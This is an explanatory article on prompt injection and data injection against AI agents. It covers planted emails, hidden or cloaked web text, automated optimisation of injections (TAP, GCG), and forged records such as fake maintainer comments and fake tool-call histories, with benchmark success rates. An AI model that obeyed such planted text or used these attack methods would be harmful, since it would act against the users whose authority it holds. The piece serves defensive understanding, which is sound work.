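# Deceiving and Exploiting AI Agents: Deceptive Data, Algorithmic Weaknesses and Connected Systems

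## What an AI agent is and where an attacker can reach it

An AI agent is a language model placed in a loop that lets it call tools, observe the results and act again until a task is done. The model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, chooses each action. The tools are functions such as reading email, searching the web or running code. Companies sell agents that write software, browse websites and handle correspondence, and many of these agents work with the user's own accounts and passwords. An attacker may be able to misuse an agent without breaking into it, by controlling something it reads or exploiting knowledge of how it chooses. The agent then does the damage with permissions it already has.

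*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrid software, part language model and part ordinary program. Programmers mostly fix the sequence of steps in ordinary software in advance, whereas an agent works out its steps while it runs, using the text it receives. Anyone who can add to that text therefore has some chance of changing the steps.

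### One turn of the loop

An assistant might have one tool that reads email and another that sends it. Its user might type, "Go through this morning's unread messages and answer anything urgent."

The software around the model first assembles the agent context, which is all the text and images the model sees at a given step. At the start, this context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and a tool description for each tool, which explains what the tool does and which inputs it takes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in OpenAI's coding agent, and an email assistant works in broadly the same way. The software turns the context into tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates more tokens. These form either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In the email example, they form a request for the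 unread mail.

The model relies on other code to open the mailbox. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and other code carries it out. When the developer's own application runs the tool, the application returns the result in a marked block inside a user message. The context now contains the text of four emails, written by four outsiders, alongside the request. The model runs again on this longer context. One email is from a client who needs a date confirmed by noon, so the model requests the sending tool with an address and a reply. The application sends the reply and adds a note of success to the context. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes to the user instead.

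Text that enters the context tends to stay there. Bolin notes that each prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so an email from the second step is still present at the twentieth, and in the user's next request too. OpenAI's agent replaces the conversation with a shorter version only when it grows too long.

An attacker could have written one of the four emails. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a nearly identical case, which OpenAI staged in-house. An automated attacker, a language model trained to find such weaknesses, put an email in a user's inbox with directions to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its directions as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.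 This happened without a leaked password or a malfunctioning tool. OpenAI used the demonstration to retrain the agent. It shows that this failure can happen, but not how often.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attacker as needing a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the inbox is the source and the sending tool is the sink. Without the sending tool, the same email could still do harm, but at worst it would produce a misleading summary rather than a resignation.

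### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent may obey an email because its language model does not reliably separate instructions from data. Databases once had a similar weakness. If a careless program pastes a visitor's text straight into a query written in SQL, the standard database language, the visitor can type a command instead of a name and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for a similar solution for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architectures then in use.

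A language model has no second input of that kind. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The user's request and the outsider's email are parts of one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it.

Models do get labels for the text they read. In Bolin's account, every item in the prompt carries a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. Developers also train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like one. This helps, but it is learned behaviour and gives much weaker protection than a parameterised query. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes that read from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece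 of text. Across four architectures, the paper reports that the style of the writing determined the perceived role and that the tags gave no reliable boundary. The probes do not measure obedience, and a model may register a passage as user-like and still ignore it. But the result explains why wrapping an email in tags is a weaker protection than it looks.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and OpenAI expects never to solve it fully. Both are unproven judgements about models as engineers now build them.

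The shared stream exposes the agent to false data as well as planted instructions. An indirect prompt injection is an attack placed in outside content that the agent later reads, and there are two kinds. In instruction injection, the agent obeys planted text as if its user or developer had written it. The resignation email was an example. In data injection, the agent mistakes planted text for trusted data, such as a sender's name or a tool's result. An example could be an email that appears to come from the finance department and gives a new account number for a supplier, without telling the agent to do anything.

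### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this sort of failure, the "confused deputy", decades before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from the computing company Tymshare. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

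The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from two sources, its invoker and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. A program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users can then pass on only the access they already have.

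The email assistant is a deputy too, since it acts with the user's authority and takes in text from people who have none. But "confused deputy" also has a narrower meaning that excludes the resignation letter. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the attack as one in which the agent is permitted to access a resource and the user is not. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salary and gets it, because the agent can read the personnel database and the employee cannot. The remedy is to check the user's permission instead of the agent's. The resignation letter would pass that check, since users may resign whenever they like. The person without authority is whoever wrote the email, and the definition covers only the permissions of the user and the agent. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper on SSRN by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, uses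 the broader sense, which is the useful one here. It counts the theft of a user's data through planted text as a confused deputy attack.

Language models also make the confused deputy problem harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the operating-system case. First, the deputy's decision depends on the prompt and on chance. Second, authority passes through a chain of people, operators, subordinate agents and services. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document or email, whereas Hardy's user had to make it explicitly. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and therefore recommends judging the danger of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

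### From wrong outputs to wrong actions

An attack on a single model produces a wrong output, such as a false label on an image or a mistranslated sentence, while an attack on an agent produces a wrong action, because other software carries out the agent's output. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the same shift from incorrect text to incorrect actions. When agents are connected, the effects of an attack can spread from one to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case involving an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides a task among other agents and decides which acts next. A user asks the orchestrator to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails requests a payment. The orchestrator forwards this request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the job was read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials,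 so the payment service accepts the order and cannot detect that a line in an email caused it.

Research reached these three levels roughly in that order. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made barely visible changes to photographs that led an image classifier to label every altered picture in their displayed sample an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples and found that many also fooled networks trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness mainly to the linear way networks respond to their inputs, and gave a fast way to produce more examples. These attacks had to be computed, whereas prompt injection can be written in ordinary language. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that commands in text submitted for translation could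 make the model GPT-3 ignore its instructions, and Willison named the attack the next day. The attacker still had to supply the input directly. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead leave the text where a model will retrieve it, which they called indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot and warned that assistants that can read and send email could spread a planted prompt like a computer worm. Models have since become less vulnerable to crude commands, and OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now look more like the social engineering that con artists use on people.

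### Three kinds of attacker

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have when the attack runs. An external attacker cannot prompt the agent directly and can only write things it may later read: web pages, emails, shared documents, or the names and descriptions of tools that others install. This is the weakest position, but Kim and colleagues consider it highly realistic. For example, anyone who knows an email assistant's address has this level of access.

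A user-level attacker talks to the agent directly or gets text into what an honest user submits. An example is a customer who tries to talk a shop's support agent into an undeserved refund. An internal attacker controls a component of the agent, such as its memory or a model with a hidden behaviour trained into it. Kim and colleagues rate internal attackers as the most severe threat and the least practical.

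Attackers can sometimes cross these boundaries. Greshake and colleagues describe a web page that slips a prompt into text its visitors copy. A visitor who pastes that text into a chatbot submits the external attacker's prompt as their own input. Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning as an internal attack. It involves planting content in an agent's stored memories or document collection so that it takes effect when recalled. Yet Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which crafted conversations alone, with no direct access to the store, got malicious records into an agent's memory. A threat assessment that dismisses internal attacks as impractical will miss cases where an outsider can work up to an insider's position.

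How far an attacker gets depends on the agent's design. Kim and colleagues compare agents on seven dimensions, including whose data the agent reads, how sensitive its access is and whether it can change anything. More flexible agents are generally more exposed. An assistant that reads mail from anyone, sees the whole mailbox and can send messages is near the exposed end of all three dimensions.

### The stages of an attack

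The resignation email took effect as soon as the agent read it. Many attacks are slower. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources and found that the planting of an attack and its activation often come apart, in time and across components. Their lifecycle has six stages, which a false supplier record can illustrate:

1. **Insertion.** The attacker puts misleading content somewhere, here an email that gives a supplier's "new" account number.
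2. **Exposure and selection.** The agent encounters the content, in this case while it sorts the inbox.
3. **Interpretation and planning.** The agent treats the content as an instruction, as evidence or as coming from an authority. Here it accepts the number as a fact about the supplier.
4. **Activation and action.** The content causes a side effect. The user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the money goes to the attacker.
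5. **Persistence and propagation.** The false number stays in the agent's memory, or reaches a colleague's agent in a message.
6. **Detection, containment and recovery.** Someone notices, revokes the agent's access, cleans the memory and looks for other payments.

In practice, the stages do not always occur in the numbered order. If the agent saved the account number in March and the invoice came in June, persistence came before activation, and a check on incoming mail in June would find nothing wrong. The defender carries out the sixth stage, which has to extend back to wherever the content entered, because deleting the email does not correct the agent's memory.

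### Six targets

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the agent's operation they aim at. They call the hostile content a trap.

| Target | Type of trap | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Content injection | Commands sit where the agent's software reads them and a person does not look, such as a web page's hidden code |
| Reasoning | Semantic manipulation | Slanted wording or framing shifts the agent's conclusion without an overt command |
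| Memory and learning | Cognitive state | False records or corrupted examples change what the agent recalls or learns |
| Action | Behavioural control | Explicit commands make the agent leak data, drop its safeguards or start subordinate agents for the attacker |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Systemic | Shared signals push many agents into the same harmful move, or one attacker runs many false identities to sway a group |
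| Human overseer | Human-in-the-loop | The agent becomes a means of exploiting the biases of the person who supervises it |

The categories overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge. The resignation email targeted the agent's actions, but it would also have targeted the agent's perception if its author had hidden the text by making it white on a white background.

The evidence is not equally strong for all six types of trap. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin's remark on X that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks". The paper is more careful, treating content injection and behavioural control as the better understood threats and the last two rows of the table as a more theoretical danger that its authors expect to grow as agents deal with one another at scale. Both statements can be true, since a proof of concept requires only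 one working demonstration. But the paper's version is the better guide to what an operator of an email assistant should worry about first.

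## Planted text that the agent obeys as an instruction

An instruction injection can fail at several points between when an attacker writes it and when an agent acts on it. These points are visible in a successful attack from WASP, a 2025 benchmark that tests web-browsing agents on working copies of the discussion forum Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. The user asked an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to upvote a forum post, while the attacker wanted the agent to change the email address on the user's account.

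To plant an instruction, an attacker needs a place to write text that the agent will read. In WASP, the attacker has an ordinary account and can add posts and comments, but cannot change the page layout or edit anyone else's text. Many earlier tests gave the attacker control of the whole page. Those tests show less about the risk of hijacking, because someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent.

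The agent then has to read the text, and the attacker does not choose when or during what task. Greshake and colleagues list ways to make this more likely, such as raising a page's rank in search results or emailing the text to someone whose assistant reads their inbox. The software between the page and the model must also pass the text on. This agent received a written outline and a labelled screenshot of each page, so anything missing from both could not have affected it.

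Next, the model has to act on what it reads. The planted text claimed that the upvote function had moved to another link. The model accepted this in its written reasoning, and the agent clicked the link. The link led to the account settings, and its address ended in a further instruction to change the email. The attacker had to put this instruction in the address because the agent kept no record of earlier pages and saw only the current page and its address.

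Lastly, the agent needs the permission and skill to carry out the planted instruction. This agent was already logged in when it started the task. It found the right field, typed in the attacker's address, saved the change and stopped without upvoting the post. A more careful attacker would have told it to upvote the post as well. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, points out that a user who receives the expected result has no reason to suspect anything else happened.

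### Starting to obey and finishing the job

WASP measures the last two steps separately. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the agent switched from the user's task to the attacker's. A fixed rule then checks whether the website's final state meets the attacker's goal. Each agent faced 84 tests, one for each combination of 21 attacker goals, two user tasks and two injection styles.

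| Agent | Began to follow the injection | Completed the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its instructions | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, no warning | 32% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank instructions by source | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, working from screenshots | 58% | 6% |
| OpenAI o1, trained to rank instructions by source | 86% | 17% |

The benchmark's designers followed one GPT-4o agent through all 21 attacks to find out where the unsuccessful ones failed. In nearly half of the 21, the agent's first action after reading the injection served the attacker. It then often clicked on something irrelevant, even while still reasoning about the attacker's goal, and occasionally it returned to the user's task. The designers called this "security through incompetence", because most of the attackers' goals took several steps and the agents were bad at multi-step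 tasks.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. An agent that starts to obey a planted instruction today is therefore more likely to finish than the right-hand column indicates, so whether it starts matters more than it did then.

### A formal statement

Let $I$ be the instructions from the developer and the user, $D$ the outside data the agent reads, and $x$ the attacker's text. Write $D \oplus x$ for the data with $x$ planted in it, and $P(a^* \mid I, D)$ for the probability that the agent takes the action $a^*$ that the attacker wants. Without the planted text this probability is low. An instruction injection works to the extent that

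$$P(a^* \mid I,\ D \oplus x) \approx P(a^* \mid I \oplus x,\ D)$$

The left side of the formula has $x$ in the data, where the attacker put it, and the right side has it in the instructions, as if the user had typed it. If the two sides are equal, the agent has treated the planted data as part of its instructions, which Kim and colleagues call "wrong instruction following". Forged data requires a different formula, because in that case the agent follows its instructions but is wrong about the facts.

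Attackers need a version they can search with. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, write the whole context as $C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})$. Here $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is everything the attacker does not control, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's text, and $C$ places one inside the other, for example in the body of an email. The attacker looks for

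$$x_{\text{adv}}^* = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P_\theta\big(y^* \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

where $y^*$ is the desired output and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. An attacker who does not know what the user will ask can maximise the sum of this probability over many sample tasks instead. Hofer and colleagues call the result a universal attack. It can work because the fixed part already contains the tool descriptions and the format for calling them, so the planted text only has to point the model at them. Greshake and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2023, when they found that an attacker could state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps.

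### Where the text sits

The simplest way to plant an instruction is in text that anyone can read, like WASP's comments. Some of this text is openly addressed to language models. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) found that 17% of the 6,648 popular domains it examined publish a file for models called llms.txt. About 70 sites used theirs to tell models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources or which of its products to recommend. These directions influenced the answers of every model tested, even when the model's own instructions marked retrieved content as untrusted. Such self-promotion is much milder than hijacking an agent, but it relies on the same weakness.

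Other text is hidden from people but present in a page's code. Browsers do not display comments or metadata, and a page's styling can make ordinary text invisible. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) used white letters one pixel high. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. About 70% of the injections were in code that browsers do not render, and styling hid many of the others.

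The same researchers ran 5,200 trials of such injections on 13 models. Compliance was highest, at up to 8%, among smaller models that read the page as plain text. It was lower when the page kept its structure, because the model could still see cues such as which part of the page a line came from. Developers who convert pages to plain text for simplicity remove these cues.

Hidden text can also be the first stage of an attack. Greshake and colleagues describe a short injection containing an instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They also describe injections that are encoded to get past filters.

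An agent that works only from screenshots doesn't see a page's hidden code, but it still reads the words in the image. The Claude agents in WASP worked this way and began to follow planted text in at least half of the tests. Greshake and colleagues also built an example of a prompt hidden in an image, anticipating models that accept images as well as text.

A site can also show agents a different page from the one people see, a technique called cloaking that websites have long used on search engines. According to Zychlinski, agents are easy to single out because many identify themselves by name, run on recognisable automation software or connect from data centres. The server checks for these signs and sends the altered page to agents and the ordinary page to everyone else. In Zychlinski's small demonstration on an internal site, people saw technical documentation, while agents saw a demand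 to authenticate themselves with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack succeeded with all three models tried, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, running in the coding tool Cursor.

Chen and colleagues looked for cloaking on the public web. They requested each page as a browser and as a named AI agent within a minute or two, and repeated the browser visits to measure how much the page normally changes. Of 4,705 popular sites, about one in five refused an agent that called itself ChatGPT-User. Only four sites sent agents text that was addressed to AI systems and missing from the browser version. On three of them, the text was documentation for coding agents or a note to AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the page it gave AI agents but not in the page it gave people and Google's search crawler.

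None of the four tried to take over an agent, so cloaked hijacking appears to be very rare on popular sites, which are also the least likely to try it. The researchers sampled less popular domains too, but their software could claim an agent's name without being able to connect from the company's own addresses. An attacker who checked the address would have sent it the harmless page.

### What makes a planted instruction persuasive

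Early injections relied on apparent authority. They imitated a system alert or an administrator's order, or used a dividing line to suggest that the earlier conversation had ended. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that a model infers who is speaking largely from the style of the writing, which helps explain why this could work. Hofer and colleagues call such attacks coercive because they try to override the user's task. In their tests, a generic false order often worked on the first try against Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, mostly ignored such orders and carried on with the user's request.

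The injections that worked on GPT-5 were closely related to the user's task. In one test, the user asked the agent to read a bill, and the attacker's text posed as the bill's payment instructions. GPT-5 noted that the account number looked odd and asked for confirmation, but it still included the attacker's details in its plan. In another, the user wanted a calendar event, and a fake notice from the calendar software claimed that the agent had to delete a certain file before it could write anything, so the deletion looked like a step towards creating the event. *AdapTools* (2026) explains that attackers match the task because a model that reviews its own plan will readily flag a call to an unrelated tool as suspicious.

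The bill is a borderline case, since it contains no overt command and could almost count as data injection. It is also harder to filter. Software can search for phrases that sound like an override, but ordinary bills contain payment instructions too.

Whether the agent obeys an instruction also depends on when the instruction reaches it. The false calendar notice arrived just as the agent was about to write to the calendar, which made a precondition plausible. WASP's link was effective for a similar reason, because the second instruction arrived with the settings page where the agent could carry it out. The kind of work matters too. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, a command with no persuasion succeeded about 25% of the time in a team-chat setting and 20% in banking, but almost never in office or travel tasks.

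Researchers have measured the effect of the planted text's position much less well than the effect of its wording. A real attacker can try many places, but *MUZZLE*, which introduces an automated attack framework for web agents, observes that existing evaluations use fixed templates or places that researchers picked by hand.

### How attackers find the wording

Most published injections began as text that a person wrote and tested. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, includes a set of these hand-written attacks, and *AgentVigil* (2025) measured their success rate at 38%. Its own program, which kept a collection of attacks and used a tree search to choose which ones to alter next, reached 71% on AgentDojo against an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini. This was an early sign that tests that use only hand-written attacks underestimate the danger.

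Hofer and colleagues compared two ways of automating the search. In each of AgentDojo's four settings (office work, banking, travel and team chat), they paired each of five user tasks with each of four attacker goals, giving 80 pairs in total. An attack counted only if a program confirmed afterwards that the agent had carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email.

One method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses a language model to rewrite failed attempts. The attacking model receives the agent's reply, a list of the tools it called and a score from 1 to 10. Another model assigns the score based on how willing the agent seemed to comply. The attacking model then writes three new versions of each surviving attempt. The search keeps the eight best and repeats this up to five times. The attacker only needs to be able to query the agent, with no access to its internal workings.

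The other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), requires access to the target model's parameters. It leaves the attacker's request unchanged and adds 15 adjustable tokens before it and 15 after. In each of 800 rounds, the program uses the gradient to estimate how swapping each token would change the probability of a chosen reply, then tests 256 promising swaps and keeps the best. The adjustable tokens end up as gibberish around a readable request. Hofer and colleagues chose a reply in which the agent agrees in plain words to do what the attacker wants, because the exact code of a tool call was too long and fragile to use as a target.

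Against Qwen3-4B, universal attacks succeeded in 45.2% of attempts when TAP rewrote the text and in 24.1% when GCG used gradients to choose tokens. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for a single-task search compared with 1.5 for GCG. The gradient seems to have contributed little. When Hofer and colleagues replaced it with random proposals on the chat and office tasks, success rose from about 25% to 33%. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar in-house attack, a random search that keeps added tokens only if they make success more likely.

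TAP's success depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. The universal attacks reached the 45.2% above with GPT-5 as the attacker, but 10.7% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Attacking models also sometimes refused to help, and a few wrote injections that included a warning to the target not to trust them.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts, partly because GPT-5 tended to ask a clarifying question when the attack needed it to act. Yet across four separate searches, the universal attacks succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. They failed every time on travel tasks, which Hofer and colleagues had kept out of the search.

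An attacker without access to the target might develop an attack on an open model and hope that it transfers. Hofer and colleagues took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and ran them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 task pairs.

| Target model | Single-task attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the attacks were developed) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
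| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks kept much of their effectiveness against models up to about 60 times larger from the same family but lost nearly all of it against other families, so size alone does not explain why they fail to transfer. Hofer and colleagues also cite a large public competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model all failed on closed models. But the transfer test used gibberish tuned to a single small model. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that tuning against several models at once might work better, and the table does not show how well TAP's ordinary sentences would transfer.

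*Learning to Inject* explains why injections are harder to optimise than jailbreaks, which only need to make a model generally compliant. An injection has to produce a particular tool call with the right details. Random attempts almost never do this, so scoring them only as successes or failures gives a search little to learn from. The paper's system, AutoInject, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning and compares each attempt with the best one so far, which provides a usable signal even when both fail. It outperformed both GCG and TAP on AgentDojo.

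### Is the flaw inherent?

One argument that injection is inherent in language models is that they read everything as a single stream of tokens, where only markers separate the user's words from a tool's output. Hofer and colleagues add that a useful agent has to follow some of the directions it finds in data, a problem that better markers would not remove. Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill wants it to use the payment details on the bill, and someone who asks it to install a program wants it to follow the manual. The agent has to judge whether to follow a direction by its source and purpose, and models are not yet reliable at this.

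Stock attacks, the fixed texts anyone can copy, no longer work well. In 2022 a single sentence could divert GPT-3. By 2026 Khodayari and colleagues found that injections collected from the web succeeded no more than 8% of the time against any model, and GPT-5 resisted most false orders. Training against injection probably explains part of the change, but the comparison between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 cannot show how much, since the two also differ in size and readiness to ask questions. Earlier training had helped less. GPT-4o-mini and o1 had both been trained to rank instructions by source, yet both began to follow the injected instructions in more than half of WASP's tests.

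These results refute the claim that the problem is "inherent" if that means nothing can lower the rate. They are all consistent with the weaker claim that training alone will not bring the rate to zero, but they do not prove it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, takes this weaker view, writing that injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

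A low success rate protects a user less if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. Against GPT-5, attacks written for a single task succeeded in 4.5% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for universal attacks, but they succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the task pairs because their successes were concentrated on the same few. Some tasks may therefore be quite safe and others much less safe than the average suggests. The remaining attacks look like ordinary bills and software notices, so a model trained to reject all such text would also be worse at paying real bills.

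## Forged records that the agent takes for trusted data

An agent that relies on false information can do what an attacker wants while carrying out its user's task. For example, when a user asks an email assistant to pay an invoice, an attacker can redirect the payment by supplying a false account number that seems to come from the finance department.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, built attacks of this kind against commercial agents and measured how often they work. Most defences against prompt injection try to stop an agent from mistaking data for instructions. Data injection gets past these defences because the agent mistakes forged data for trusted data.

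### The trusted and untrusted parts of a record

Choi and colleagues divide the data an agent reads into a trusted part, $D_T$, and an untrusted part, $D_U$. The trusted part comes from the tool or the agent's own software, and includes an email's sender, the author of a comment and the record of which tools the agent has already called. The untrusted part is whatever an outsider can write, such as the subject and body of an email. A single email contains both parts, because the email tool writes the field names and the mail service fills in the sender.

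The agent uses the trusted part to decide how much to believe the rest. For example, a user might tell the agent to act only on messages from a manager, and it can follow that rule only if it knows who sent each message.

As before, let $I$ be the instructions, $x$ the attacker's text and $\oplus$ the act of planting one in the other. Write $\text{LLM}(I, D)$ for the model's output, meaning its tool calls and final answer. The attacker can write only in the untrusted part, and a data injection succeeds if the output is nearly the same as if the tool itself had supplied $x$:

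$$\text{LLM}\big(I, (D_T,\ D_U \oplus x)\big) \approx \text{LLM}\big(I, (D_T \oplus x,\ D_U)\big)$$

In an instruction injection the attacker does the same thing, but the model responds as if $x$ were part of $I$. With a forged record, $I$ is unchanged and the agent still does the user's task, but on false data, so a check that compares its actions with the user's request may find nothing wrong.

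This definition excludes ordinary lies. If a stranger falsely writes that a supplier has changed banks, the agent may accept the claim but still correctly identify the stranger as its source.

### Why the punctuation need not be right

Tools often return their results in JSON, a text format that puts quotation marks around names and values and curly braces around each record. Programmers call these characters delimiters because they mark where each piece of data begins and ends. An ordinary program reads them with a parser, which applies fixed rules. If the body of an email contains a quotation mark, the tool puts a backslash in front of it so the parser treats it as part of the text, which means an outsider can type anything into the body without ending it.

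A language model infers where a record ends from the text as a whole, so a passage laid out like a new record can pass for one even if a parser would reject its punctuation. Choi and colleagues call forging records this way probabilistic delimiter injection. SQL injection, by contrast, fails unless the attacker's characters match the database's syntax exactly.

In the invoice example, the outsider sends one email. Its body opens with a greeting, followed by text formatted to look like the start of a second email from the finance department.

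| | What the email tool returned | How the model may read it |
|---|---|---|
| First email: sender | The outsider | The outsider |
| First email: body | A greeting, then text laid out like another email | A greeting |
| Second email: sender | No such email | The finance department |
| Second email: body | No such email | A new account number for the supplier |

The model may read this text as two emails, although a parser would count only one. The user then asks the agent to pay the invoice to the account that finance supplied, and the agent pays the outsider. Choi and colleagues tested the first half of such an attack on ChatGPT and Claude, each connected to an email account. When asked who had sent a message, both assistants named the forged sender.

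### A false button, a false author and a false check

Forged data can also redirect a click. A web agent's model often receives a summary of the page in which every element has a number. To click a button, the model outputs the button's number, and the agent's software finds the matching button. Choi and colleagues posted a product review on a test shop page. Part of the review imitated the summary's entry for a "Read More" button but used the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the user asked the agent to summarize the reviews, it tried to open the rest of the review and instead bought the product.

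The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. All three agents numbered page elements in order, so an attacker could predict the right number. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gave each element a random identifier.

Coding agents were vulnerable to forged authorship. Developers discuss errors in public GitHub threads, where anyone can comment, so a careful developer might tell an agent to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer recommended. The agents generally respected this restriction and refused commands from other users. Choi and colleagues then posted a comment containing what looked like a second comment, in which a maintainer recommended a software package. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all treated the fake comment as the maintainer's and ran the attacker's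 command.

The same three agents also accepted a false record of their own work. The user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looked good. The attacker's description of the change included a fake record of the agent calling the tool that fetches the code, followed by a result showing harmless code. The agent concluded that it had already fetched the code, so it reviewed the harmless version and merged the real, malicious one. This forgery gives an attacker more freedom than the other two because it can imitate the result of any tool the agent has.

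All three coding agents ask the user's permission before running a command, unless the user has changed the default. These requests did not help much, because the agent used the forged facts to explain the command. When Claude Code asked for permission to install the package, it said the maintainer had suggested it. A developer could have caught the forgery by opening the thread on GitHub, but then the agent would have saved the developer little work.

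Accounts of the approval step in Claude in Chrome differ. Choi and colleagues describe a dialog that asked permission to click without identifying the button. *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the security company FPT IS, describes a plan that the user approves before the agent has read the page. In both versions, the user could not see that the agent was about to buy something. FPT IS adds that the model, Claude Opus 4.8, recognised the trick after placing the order and refused to click "OK" on the receipt, but this did not affect the purchase.

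### Tests on six models

These demonstrations show that data injection can work on real products. To measure how often it works, Choi and colleagues first tested six models without any agent software. They wrote 157 test cases, of which 112 used JSON records such as emails, calendar events and GitHub comments, and 45 used web-page summaries in Nanobrowser's format. Each model answered simple questions about the data, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the planted data.

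| Model | Attack success on JSON | Attack success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models answered 81% to 85% of the JSON questions and nearly all of the web questions correctly, so difficulty with the format does not explain the web failures. The table only partly supports FPT IS's conclusion that switching to a stronger model does not help. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better on both formats than the cheaper models from the same developers, though a third of the web attacks still worked on them. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5-mini.

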